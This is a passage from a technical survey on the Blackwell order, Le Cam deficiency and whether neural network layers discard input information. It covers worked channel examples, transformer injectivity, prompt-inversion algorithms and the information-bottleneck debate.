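For layers without noise, with the input as the unknown, the Blackwell order is the same as refinement. If layer g refines layer f, then f(x) = p(g(x)) for some function p, and p is a garbling that uses no randomness. Conversely, suppose that some random process turns the state of g into the state of f. If g(x) = g(x′), the process starts from the same state for both inputs, so its output has the same distribution. Because f is deterministic, that distribution puts all its probability on one state, so f(x) = f(x′). Allowing random processing therefore doesn't make any more pairs of noiseless layers comparable, and layers A and B of the running example remain incomparable.

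The ranking can change when the unknown is something other than the input. A ranks above B when the unknown is the parity of x, but below B when the unknown is whether x is at least 4. So a claim that one layer is more informative than another is incomplete unless it specifies the unknown.

Blackwell's theorem also implies that a representation h(X) is predictively sufficient for a target Y exactly when it is as good as the input X for every decision about Y, under any loss. Since h(X) is always a garbling of X, the two are equally good exactly when X is also a garbling of h(X). This means that someone who has only h(X) can draw a substitute input with the same distribution as X given each value of Y, which is equivalent to predictive sufficiency.

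### An erased bit and a flipped bit

It is easy to find pairs of noisy channels that the Blackwell order cannot rank. For example, let the unknown be a fair bit. Channel E outputs the bit with probability 0.6 and a question mark otherwise. Channel F always outputs a bit, which is wrong with probability 0.1.

| | E (erases 40%) | F (flips 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the bit | 0.6 bits | 0.531 bits |
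| Chance of guessing the bit correctly | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Average payoff if a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 10 and abstaining earns 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

E removes all uncertainty six times in ten and none otherwise, so it provides 0.6 bits. F has a 10% error rate, which leaves about 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 0.531. But F is better for guessing. A reader of F is right with probability 0.9, while a reader of E has to guess blindly after a question mark and is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. E is better if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses 10. The reader of E then answers only after seeing a bit and scores 0.6 on average. The reader of F would expect 0.9 − 0.1 · 10 = −0.1 from answering, so they abstain.

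Each channel is strictly better for one decision, so neither is a garbling of the other. To reproduce F from E, let a be the probability of outputting 0 after seeing 0, and c the probability of outputting 0 after seeing 1. Question marks are equally common for both values of the bit, so the probability of outputting 0 differs between the two values by 0.6(a − c), which is at most 0.6. For F the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an erasure channel can reproduce F only if it erases at most 20% of the time. F can't reproduce E either, because E sometimes outputs 0 when the bit is 0 but never when it is 1. Both outputs of F are possible for both values of the bit, so any processing of F that sometimes outputs 0 can do so when the bit is 1.

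E has more mutual information with the bit than F does for every distribution of the bit. Rauh and colleagues call a channel with this property *more capable*. The data processing inequality implies that a channel is at least as capable as any of its garblings, but a more capable channel can still be worse for some decisions, as E is compared with F.

We can also compare channels by the beliefs they produce. After reading E, someone assigns a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1 to the bit being 1, and these beliefs occur 30%, 40% and 30% of the time. After reading F, they assign 0.1 or 0.9, equally often. A better channel spreads beliefs further from the starting value while keeping the same average. For two states, Börgers gives a test that compares the areas under the cumulative distributions of belief from 0 up to each threshold t. The better channel must have at least as large an area at every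 t. At t = 0.1 the area is 0.03 for E and 0 for F, but at t = 0.5 it is 0.15 for E and 0.20 for F, so neither channel passes.

Incomparable channels can become comparable with several independent readings of the same state, for example from running a noisy network repeatedly on one input. In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) prove that for two states, outside borderline cases, one channel dominates another in large enough samples exactly when it has higher Rényi divergences. These are a family of measures of how much a channel's output differs between the states.

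An erasure channel dominates another channel exactly when its erasure probability is at most twice the error rate of the best guess of a fair input bit from the other channel's output.

| Readings | Chance that E erases all of them | Twice F's error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | incomparable |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.2 | E dominates |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.056 | incomparable |
| 4 | 0.0256 | 0.056 | E dominates |

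A second reading of F does not reduce the error rate, because there is no way to break the tie when the two readings disagree, but a third allows a majority vote. With four or more readings, E always dominates. Mu and colleagues report another pair of channels in which one dominates the other with two readings but not with three.

### When channels have no join or meet

Any two partitions have a join and a meet. Bertschinger and Rauh show that the same is true of channels when the unknown has two possible values, but not when it has three or more.

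We can write down both bounds for E and F. The least informative channel that is at least as informative as both reveals the bit with probability 0.6 and otherwise gives a hint that is correct with probability 0.75. Replacing the hints with question marks gives E. Treating the hints as the bit gives F, whose output is correct with probability 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.75 = 0.9. The most informative channel that we can simulate from either E or F is F with a quarter of its outputs erased at random.

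The proof for larger sets of states is geometric. Under a given channel, a rule that answers yes or no after each observation, possibly at random, has some probability of answering "yes" in each state. These probabilities are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all such rules fill a convex region called a zonotope. One channel's region contains another's exactly when the first channel is at least as good in every decision problem with two actions.

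With two states, comparing these regions is enough to decide the Blackwell order. The regions are polygons, and the smallest convex region that contains two of them is always the region of some channel. With three or more states, that smallest region may not belong to any channel, and two channels can then have many common upper bounds but no least one. "All the information in either layer" and "all the information in both layers" therefore always have exact meanings for noiseless layers, but may not have unique meanings for noisy ones.

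### Measuring how badly one channel imitates another

The linear program returns only yes or no, and a tiny change in either channel can change its answer. In 1964 Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of how far one channel is from imitating another, the *deficiency*:

δ(P,Q) = min over G of max over states s of d(GPₛ, Qₛ).

Here Pₛ is the distribution of P's output in state s, and d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. The deficiency is the error of the best garbling of P in its worst state. It is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P, and it usually changes when P and Q are swapped.

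Suppose we use E to imitate F, and let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that the imitation outputs 0 when the bit is 0 and when it is 1. For F, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The two errors add up to at least (0.9 − p₀) + (p₁ − 0.1) = 0.8 − (p₀ − p₁). Since p₀ − p₁ is at most 0.6, this sum is at least 0.2, so the larger error is at least 0.1. Replacing each question mark with a fair coin toss gives p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.2, so both errors are 0.1 and δ(E,F) = 0.1.

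Suppose we imitate E from F with error δ in the worse state, and let α and β be the probabilities that the imitation outputs 0 when F outputs 0 and when F outputs 1. E never outputs 0 when the bit is 1, so 0.1α + 0.9β ≤ δ. E outputs 0 with probability 0.6 when the bit is 0, so 0.9α + 0.1β ≥ 0.6 − δ. Multiplying the first condition by nine gives 0.9α + 8.1β ≤ 9δ. The left side is at least 0.9α + 0.1β, so 0.6 − δ ≤ 9δ, and δ is at least 0.06. We can reach this value by keeping each output of F with probability 0.6 and replacing it with a question mark otherwise. This imitation outputs question marks at the right rate, but it outputs the wrong bit 6% of the time. So δ(F,E) = 0.06.

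The deficiency δ(P,Q) limits how much worse decisions based on P can be than decisions based on Q. If losses lie between 0 and B, someone with P can come within B · δ(P,Q) of any expected loss achievable with Q by imitating Q as closely as possible and then following the decision rule for Q. In each state, this changes the probabilities of the actions by at most δ(P,Q) in total variation, so the expected loss changes by at most B · δ(P,Q).

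The bound is exact for guessing the bit, where losses have a range of 1 and E does worse than F by 0.1. In the bet with a penalty of 10, payoffs have a range of 11, so the bound is 0.66, and F does worse than E by 0.6. If we lower the penalty to 9, the reader of F still gains nothing by answering, but the range falls to 10 and the bound to 0.6, which equals the difference. A single decision problem can therefore establish a lower limit on deficiency, just as an explicit garbling establishes an upper limit. *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Shuffled Histograms from a Retained Statistic* (2026) gives the general formula for finite channels, which expresses deficiency as a maximum over weights on the states and test functions on the observations.

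For representations, only one direction of deficiency is informative. *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (2025) points out that the deficiency from the input to the representation is always zero, since we can compute the representation from the input. To show that the representation keeps what matters, we need a small deficiency from the representation back to the input. An explicit decoder can certify this by reconstructing inputs from the representation. If the distribution of reconstructed inputs is within ε of the original in every state of the world, no decision with losses between 0 and 1 becomes worse by more than ε. The same decoder must work in every state of the world. A separate decoder for each pair of states would not be enough, because the user does not know which pair contains the true state.

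### Features for tasks nobody has chosen yet

Researchers often train a representation on unlabelled data before they know how it will be used. *Le Cam meets LeCun* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2014) uses deficiency to define what such a representation should achieve. It fixes the distribution of the input X and lets everything else vary, including the unknown, its relation to X, the actions and the loss. Features are *generic of quality ε* if using them instead of X never increases the best expected loss by more than ε times the largest absolute value of the loss.

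It might seem that checking this would require a search through all possible tasks. van Rooyen and Williamson prove that one task is the worst, namely naming the exact input. Features are generic of quality ε if and only if some decoder recovers x from them with an error probability of at most ε/2. (They omit the one-half from total variation, so by their convention the deficiencies of E and F would be 0.2 and 0.12.)

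In the running example, each cell of layer A contains two equally likely numbers, so the best decoder names x correctly half the time. Its error probability is 1/2, which gives a quality of ε = 1. The task of reporting whether x is at least 4 reaches this limit. If a right answer has a loss of −1 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, the expected loss is −1 using the input and 0 using A, a difference of 1.

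The theorem connects generic features to the autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that reconstructs it. It also shows that the reconstruction error of a stack of layers is at most the sum of the errors at each step. For example, if A feeds C, a decoder recovers x from A half the time and A from C half the time, so the bound on the total error is 1. The actual error of recovering x from C is 3/4.

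Exact reconstruction is a strict requirement, as van Rooyen and Williamson acknowledge. A representation of photographs that loses one irrelevant pixel may fail it and still be excellent for recognising animals. They also give the example of repeated normal measurements with an unknown mean, where the sample average is sufficient for the mean but nobody can reconstruct the individual measurements from it. They suggest restricting the family of losses to one between a single task and every possible task, but leave the theory of such families open.

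*The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2018) turns deficiency into a training objective for a known task. It starts from the variational information bottleneck, in which a noisy encoder draws a state for each input, a decoder forecasts the label from that state, and a penalty limits how much information the state carries about the input. The original bottleneck averages the log loss of the forecasts over possible states. Banerjee and Montúfar average the forecasts first, then take the log loss. The resulting loss measures how badly the encoder and decoder together imitate the true channel from input to label, with a logarithmic divergence in place of total variation.

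Their loss is never larger than the usual one, because the negative logarithm is convex. The two losses are equal when training draws only one state per input. In their experiments, the method could produce representations closer to minimal sufficiency while keeping robust test accuracy in classification.

### Transfer between sensors and audits of learned features

Suppose we have labelled images from a good camera and want a classifier for a bad one. A common approach is to train features whose distributions look the same for both cameras. Akdemir (2025), in *Le Cam Distortion*, argues that this can only succeed by discarding detail that the good camera captures and the bad one does not. Using deficiency, we would instead convert images only from the good camera's quality to the bad one's. Adding noise to sharp images can simulate blurred or noisy ones, but no processing can reliably remove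 the noise. If the distribution of simulated images is within ε of the bad camera's for every class, then a classifier's expected losses on simulated and real images differ by at most Bε, where B is the maximum loss.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Akdemir reports that this approach kept 81.2% accuracy on the original images, while CycleGAN, a method that translates between two sets of images, caused a 34.7% drop. A method that leaves the original features alone should preserve their accuracy, so this result is better evidence for the argument about lost detail than for success on the degraded images. The guarantee also depends on deficiency, which the experiments do not measure. Akdemir instead trains the simulators to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy, an easily estimated distance between samples that is only a proxy for deficiency. The direction in the paper's theorem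 on sufficiency also needs checking, because the theorem reverses the two arguments of the paper's own definition.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) keeps Le Cam's idea of a shortfall but measures it for a single loss. It defines a representation's deficiency as the extra expected loss from using the representation instead of the input. For log loss, this is the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|h(X)).

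Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, use a comparison of this kind to audit a safety component. Their controller decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, decline a request or assist. It sees a few features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to describe a model's internal state with a small number of active features. Li and Shen compare the controller with an ideal one that knows the full situation and policy, and they split the extra loss into three parts:

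- *Information gap*: the loss that remains even with the best possible rule, because the features merge situations that need different responses.
- *Accessibility gap*: the additional loss from allowing only a certain family of rules, such as linear ones.
- *Fitting gap*: the additional loss from imperfect training within that family.

With 16 on/off features from one layer of Qwen2.5, a small language model, the three gaps were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022 on a loss scale from 0 to 1. Better rules and training could remove the last two gaps, which make up a little over half of the excess loss, but only different inputs to the controller could remove the first.

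Li and Shen also had two people rate responses from another small model, SmolLM2. The controller saw two on/off features and the text of the policy. On 96 situations from policy areas not used to choose the features, the information gap was 0.117 with one autoencoder and 0.108 with another. On an earlier sample of 80 situations, which included areas used for fitting, both gaps were about 0.035.

For example, one user wanted an acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral, and another wanted fabricated supporting documents. Both features were off for both requests, so the controller had to treat them alike. With full information, assisting the first user and refusing the second gives an average loss of 0.05. The best common response is to refuse both, with a loss of 0.3125. Li and Shen chose this pair after looking at the data, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur.

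Two on/off features have four combinations, enough to encode which of three responses is best. The gap therefore comes from which distinctions these features draw, not from how many features there are. Li and Shen do not establish whether the model's state lacked the missing distinctions or whether selecting features and reducing them to on or off removed them. The full-information benchmark also picks the lowest of three noisy ratings in each situation, which tends to make the gap look larger than it is.

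### Can the Blackwell order define knowledge?

Some researchers in AI alignment have proposed the Blackwell order as a step towards a formal definition of knowledge. They want to find out what a system knows without trusting its answers, and to distinguish a system that understands people from one that has only stored recordings of them. They propose that knowledge is information kept in a form useful for a wide range of goals. The Blackwell order appears suitable because it defines "more useful" without reference to a particular goal.

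Rauh and colleagues found an example that seems to cast doubt on this reading. An unknown S has three values, and a function f merges two of them, 0 and 1. Two channels, X₁ and X₂, each output a bit.

| S | Probability of S | Chance that X₁ = 1 | Chance that X₂ = 1 | Action that earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0 | neither |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 | left |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | right |

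The output of X₁ depends on S only through f(S). Averaged over the two merged values, X₂ also outputs 1 with probability 1/3, so the channels are equally informative about f(S). X₂ also helps distinguish S = 0 from S = 1, and it carries about 0.66 bits of information about S, compared with 0.31 for X₁. One would expect X₂ to be at least as good for every decision.

For the payoffs in the table, however, X₁ is better. A reader of either channel does best by choosing left after 0 and right after 1. With X₁, this earns 3/8 · 2/3 + 1/4 = 1/2 on average. With X₂, it earns 3/8 · 1/3 + 1/4 = 3/8. X₂ is very informative about S = 0, where the choice doesn't affect the payoff, but when S = 1 it leads to the wrong choice two times in three. We can obtain X₁ from X₂ by *coarse-graining*, which means replacing S with f(S) and then drawing an output from X₂'s average output distribution for that value.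 Coarse-graining can therefore make a channel more useful for a decision, as it does here.

One reply is that the paradox mixes two kinds of task. The claim that the channels are equally good about f(S) applies only to tasks whose payoff depends on f(S) and the action. In the example, choosing left earns 1 when S is 1 and nothing when S is 0. Because f merges these two values, no payoff table for f(S) can express that difference. The two kinds of task are easy to confuse because, as Rauh and colleagues note, someone who knew f(S) could always choose the best action. But someone with incomplete information also needs to know how much a mistake would reduce the payoff, and that depends on S itself.

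The reply also rejects the suggestion that discarding information improved X₂. Coarse-graining is a pre-garbling, which changes how the world produces the observation, while Blackwell's theorem concerns processing after the observation. No one who has only the output of X₂ can turn it into X₁. Scientists sometimes replace a quantity they cannot observe with one simulated from a proxy, and Rauh and colleagues warn that supporting better decisions does not show that the simulated version is more faithful.

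This answers the paradox, but a more serious objection to the proposal remains. Every piece of information is useful for some goal, because we can always invent a bet on it. A criterion that counts all goals equally therefore cannot separate important knowledge from trivia. It also cannot separate understanding from storage. If a machine computes a theory of psychology from its recordings, the theory is a garbling of those recordings, so the Blackwell order never ranks the theory above the recordings.

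Without limits on the goals that count or the computation a reader may use, the Blackwell order ranks no representation above the raw input, and every layer that keeps all inputs separate ties with it. Either limit would make a difference, but we could also apply it to Shannon's measures, so the limit, rather than the Blackwell order, would supply the missing part of the definition.

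## Do neural networks discard any of their input?

The layers of a language model normally keep all inputs separate. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for models that write text from left to right, almost surely gives different prompts different states at the last token. A map that always gives different inputs different outputs is called *injective*.

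The result is compatible with the fact that parts of a transformer merge vectors. Layer normalization, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so it gives the same output for two vectors that differ only by a constant added to every entry. But a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts, so only finitely many vectors reach layer normalization, and it can merge other vectors without merging any two of these.

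### Why collisions have probability zero

Suppose a layer takes the three binary digits of x in the running example and computes one number, h(x) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃, with random weights from a continuous distribution. The inputs 3 (011) and 4 (100) share a state only if w₂ + w₃ = w₁. That equation describes a plane in the space of weights, and a plane has no volume, so a random draw lands on it with probability zero. The 28 pairs of inputs produce 13 different planes, which together still have no volume. One real number therefore almost surely separates all eight inputs. The layer would merge inputs as layer A does only if w₁ were exactly 0.

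The theorem extends this reasoning to a transformer with a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum prompt length. The initial weights can come from any distribution with a density, such as a normal or uniform one, and training can take any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, no two different prompts have the same final-layer state at the last token.

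The theorem also requires every component to be *real-analytic*, meaning it equals a convergent power series around every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products, compositions and quotients with non-zero denominators. The states of a transformer built from such components are therefore real-analytic functions of its weights, and so is the squared distance between the states for two prompts. That distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume.

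To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different representations. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, they switch off everything except the vectors that encode each token and its position. If the first difference comes earlier, they set one attention head to copy the mismatched token to the last position. Each pair of prompts therefore shares a representation only on a set of weights with zero volume, and the union of finitely many such sets also has zero volume.

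Training could in principle move the weights to values that produce a collision. With the loss θ²/2, a gradient step of size 1 sends every starting value to θ = 0. A step of size η on a loss L is the map φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ). For a transformer, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of φ is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of zero volume. Elsewhere, φ can stretch or bend a small region but cannot reduce its volume to zero. Weights that had a probability density before the step therefore still have one afterwards. The same argument applies to every step, whichever training examples it uses.

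von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, applied the argument to each layer separately. At any layer, either some pair of prompts collides for all weights or almost no weights produce a collision. The embedding layer is of the first kind, since its vector at the last position does not depend on earlier tokens. The extension covers Adam, a common optimizer, but not training that clips gradients or updates weights in low precision, as the training of many large models does.

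The known exceptions are mostly artificial. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding vector, swapping one for the other changes nothing. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not real-analytic, but Nikolaou and colleagues found that all 18 well-known language models they checked use real-analytic activation functions. However, several of these models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, send each token to a few selected subnetworks. This hard selection is not real-analytic, so the theorem as stated does not cover those models.

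A more basic limitation is that the theorem cannot guarantee anything about a particular stored model, because it allows exceptions on a set of weight settings with volume zero. Computers store weights with a fixed number of digits, so the possible settings form a finite set, which has volume zero and could consist entirely of exceptions. Only tests can show whether collisions occur in a stored model.

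### Searches for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code and compared the last-token states of every pair in six language models, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found no collisions. The closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.129 at the middle one. For the final layer, the paper gives two different minimum distances, 0.620 and 1.274, both far above the threshold. The closest pairs were nearly identical pieces of code, often differing only by blank lines at the end.

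A further test took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each one with every token in the vocabulary. For Gemma 3 1B, this produced about 343 billion pairs that differed only in the last token, again without a collision. The tests still cover a negligible share of possible prompts, since a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens allows 2³⁴⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

Rounding the states themselves can cause collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and still found no collisions. Von Strauss instead rounded the states of Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding the weights defines a slightly different function whose outputs can still be precise, whereas rounding the states merges any two that round to the same values.

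### Recovering the prompt

An injective map has an inverse, but computing it may be hard. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the states at all positions of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most T·V trials. In practice, SIPIT uses gradients to choose good candidates. It recovered all of 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds each on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

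Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also reconstructed prompts from GPT-2's last-layer states at every position. Their method searches among continuous vectors and chooses an actual token only at the end. It recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly, and most of its errors were common function words such as articles and prepositions. SIPIT recovered every prompt in a comparable set and was at least 27 times faster.

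Neither experiment recovered a prompt from the last vector alone. When the vectors at all positions are available, each has to identify only one token, given the tokens before it, which takes at most 17 bits for a vocabulary of 2¹⁷. The last vector alone would have to identify the entire prompt. Injectivity guarantees that this is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

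### Why exact information cannot register learning

If every prompt has its own state, each cell of the partition contains exactly one prompt. The uncertainty H(X|h(X)) is then zero, so the mutual information I(X;h(X)) equals H(X), the entropy of the prompts. This is true before and after training, at every layer where the map is injective. The state is also sufficient for every target, including targets the network was never trained to predict.

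Such a state is seldom minimal, meaning that it usually keeps more information about the input than it needs to predict the next word. Nikolaou and colleagues placed 10,000 different passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" in every case, but the final states in Llama 3.1 8B were still at least 6.2 apart. An exact measure of information cannot show whether training has made the differences between those passages less prominent.

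This limitation was at the centre of a dispute about the *information bottleneck*. In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed choosing a representation Z of an input X by minimizing

I(X;Z) − β·I(Y;Z),

where Y is the target and β sets how much information about the target is worth. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 that deep networks solve this problem in two phases. In the first, I(Y;Z) rises as the network fits its training data. In the second, I(X;Z) falls as the network compresses the input, which was supposed to explain why it performs well on new data.

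Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017 in small networks with twelve binary inputs. To calculate I(X;Z), they divided the range of each neuron's output into 30 intervals and recorded only which interval the output fell in. Andrew Saxe and colleagues argued in 2018 that the second phase came from those intervals and from the shape of the neurons' activation function.

One neuron is enough to show the effect. Its input x is again a number from 0 to 7, and it computes tanh(w(x − 3.5)). The function tanh is increasing and flattens out towards −1 and 1. We divide the range from −1 to 1 into four equal intervals.

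| Weight w | Intervals in use | Information by interval | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits |

As the weight grows, the states first spread across the intervals and then crowd into the two outermost ones, so the measured information rises and then falls, even though the neuron never merges any inputs. With a ReLU neuron and intervals of the same width, the measured information rises to 2 bits and stays there, because ReLU has no upper limit. Saxe and colleagues also found no general compression phase in ReLU networks, and some of those networks still performed well on new data.

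Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that in a deterministic network with real-valued states, the exact mutual information I(X;Z) is usually constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones. An estimate that falls during training must therefore reflect something else, which they identified as clustering, since states for inputs with the same label often move closer together. They added noise to the neurons to make the mutual information meaningful. Compression then appeared in some networks, but it was not necessary for good performance on new data.

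Artemy Kolchinsky and colleagues found a separate problem with the objective when the input determines the label. I(Y;Z) can then reach at most the smaller of I(X;Z) and H(Y). The best state carries exactly H(Y) bits, all about the label, if β is above 1, and no information if β is below 1. Varying β therefore never singles out anything in between. The intermediate trade-offs are also uninteresting, because a state that reveals the label with some probability and is otherwise blank can achieve any of them.

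The original account's claim that training reduces the exact I(X;Z) fails for deterministic injective networks. The remaining claim is that training compresses the geometry of the representations, and whether this holds depends on the measure. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues extended each of 100 prompts with 1,000 different tokens. The average smallest distance between the resulting states grew from 1.85 at the first layer to 4.64 at the twelfth, so the deeper states were easier to tell apart by this measure. Over the same layers, the states became more compressed as measured by their intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions they vary in, which fell from about 21 to 16.

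### The limit set by finite precision

The theorem treats states as lists of real numbers with unlimited digits, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 2¹⁷ tokens, there are 2^(17n) prompts of n tokens. At 3,856 tokens or more, there are more prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a last-token state, whatever the weights.

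These sizes are close to those of Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts prompts of about 131,000 tokens. At that length there are on average at least 2^2,162,688 prompts for each possible state, but almost all of those prompts are gibberish. For realistic text, what matters is that I(X;h(X)) cannot exceed 65,536 bits. If text carried 4 bits per token, it would reach this limit only after about 16,000 tokens. A real network probably loses distinctions between prompts sooner, since its states occupy a small part of the available range.

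This limit applies only to the state at a single position. Across all positions, a layer has 65,536 bits of state for each 17-bit token, which is always enough to represent every prompt differently.

### Measures with a tolerance

A network could satisfy the theorem even if changing a word moved its state by only 10⁻³⁰. To detect such near-collisions, von Strauss divided the distance between two prompts' states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. For the pairs that were hardest to separate, this ratio fell substantially as prompts grew longer, but it did not drift systematically while a small GPT-2 model was trained from scratch.

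Any measure of information loss based on distance needs a tolerance, and it lacks the advantage partitions have of not depending on the scale of the states. Doubling every entry of every state leaves the partition unchanged but makes the states easier to distinguish at a fixed tolerance.

Adding noise to a layer's state makes the layer a noisy channel, so mutual information and the Blackwell order give non-trivial answers again. Suppose a reader sees a state plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and has to tell two equally likely inputs apart. If their states are 2σ apart, the best guess is wrong about 16% of the time. If they are 0.2σ apart, it is wrong about 46% of the time. Here "discarded" means that the noise hides the distinction. Unless the network itself runs with that noise, the loss occurs only in the noisy copy of the state.

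Quantization, which rounds states to a grid, produces a true partition, but its cells depend on where the grid lines fall. Two states on opposite sides of a line count as different even if they are closer together than two states that share a cell and count as the same.

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, learn the rounding instead. They train a network to convert a state into a string of bits and reconstruct the state from the string, optimizing for both accurate reconstruction and low entropy in the bits. They applied it to Llama 3.2 1B on 262,144 sentences, at token positions from 1 to 1,024. At each layer, the entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it levelled off later and at a higher value. Cho and colleagues infer that each layer has a fixed bandwidth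 and discards or distorts whatever exceeds it. The measurement supports only the weaker claim that the number of bits needed to describe the states to the autoencoder's accuracy stops growing, because we can't tell from this total which tokens the bits describe.

**Similar states.** Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, describe what a state contains by collecting the inputs that produce similar states. For a state z and a tolerance ε, the *ε-preimage* is the set

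{x : D(h(x), z) ≤ ε},

where D is a measure of distance. Listing all possible inputs is rarely feasible, so they train a second network to propose inputs for a given state. They then run each proposal through the original model to check its distance.

One test used a small transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, the number of times v occurs before the bar. The tolerance ε was 10% of the length of the state vector. In one example, the target letter g occurred three times. Partway through the first layer, at the position of the target letter, the ε-preimage contained inputs with three or four g's. By the end of the layer, it contained only inputs with three. In the second layer, at the position of the colon, it also contained inputs with three c's or three m's. The count had become prominent and the letter's identity had largely disappeared, which makes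 sense because the answer depends only on the count. The identity disappeared in the sense that changing the letter moves the state by less than the tolerance, though the exact states may all still differ.

Unlike cells, ε-preimages overlap. Suppose that the state is x itself, a number from 0 to 7, and the tolerance is 1. The ε-preimage of 3 is {2,3,4} and that of 4 is {3,4,5}. Similarity is not transitive, because 2 is similar to 3 and 3 is similar to 4, but 2 is not similar to 4. The sets therefore do not form a partition, and merging those that overlap would put every number in the same cell. The distance in the letter-counting test is also not symmetric, because it divides by the length of the chosen state. For example, 9 and 10 are within 10% of each other if the chosen state is 10, but not if it is 9.

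This changes Aumann's account of knowledge. Here, a reader knows an event when the whole ε-preimage lies inside it. At x = 3, the reader knows that x is 2, 3 or 4. At x = 2 and x = 4, the reader does not know this, because the ε-preimages there include 1 and 5 respectively. At x = 3, the reader cannot rule out 2 or 4, and so knows the event without knowing that they know it, which cannot happen with partitions.

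The tolerance ε is also a matter of judgement. Huang and colleagues varied it until the inputs in the set had something coherent in common. This is reasonable for generating hypotheses, but it makes the resulting set weak evidence that the network distinguishes inputs at the same boundary.

**Reconstruction error.** Another approach is to train a decoder to recover the input, or some target C, from the state Z. Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable*, split the decoder's expected log loss into three parts:

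expected log loss = H(C|X) + I(C;X|Z) + decoder mismatch.

As in the earlier identity for log loss, the second term is the information the representation has lost. The third, mismatch, is the extra loss from a decoder whose forecasts are not the best possible. If we want to recover x from layer A, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. A decoder that assigns probability 1/2 to each number in the cell has a loss of 1 bit. One that ignores the state and assigns 1/8 to every number has a loss of 3 bits, 2 of which are mismatch.

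None of the terms can be negative, so a low loss proves that the representation has discarded little, but a high loss does not prove that it has discarded much. Santoso and colleagues give the example of a state that stores two random bits in swapped order. A decoder that reads only the first position gets no information about the first bit, although the state contains both bits.

Santoso and colleagues also trained two text encoders of the same design on corrupted text. The first learned to give similar states to different versions of a text, and the second also learned to predict the clean characters. When corrupted texts were matched to their counterparts, with the correct length supplied, the top match was right 13.5% of the time with the first encoder and 98.8% with the second. A correct match shows that the states differ between texts, but not that a decoder could read every character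 from them. Santoso and colleagues also trained a speech synthesizer on each encoder's frozen states. On corrupted text, the word error rate was 99% with the first encoder and 22% with the second. The first encoder may have merged texts, or it may have stored them in a form the synthesizer could not use.

### Training as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, revived the two-phase account for large language models, using a softer version of the intervals. They scale each state to length 1 and compare its direction with a set of random reference directions. For each state, they divide a total weight of 1 among those directions, giving more weight to the nearer ones. They then average the weights over states. The entropy of this average is high when the states point in many different directions. To estimate information about a label, such as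 the current token, they subtract from this entropy the average entropy among states that share the label. They average over all layers and use 10,000 texts from a web crawl.

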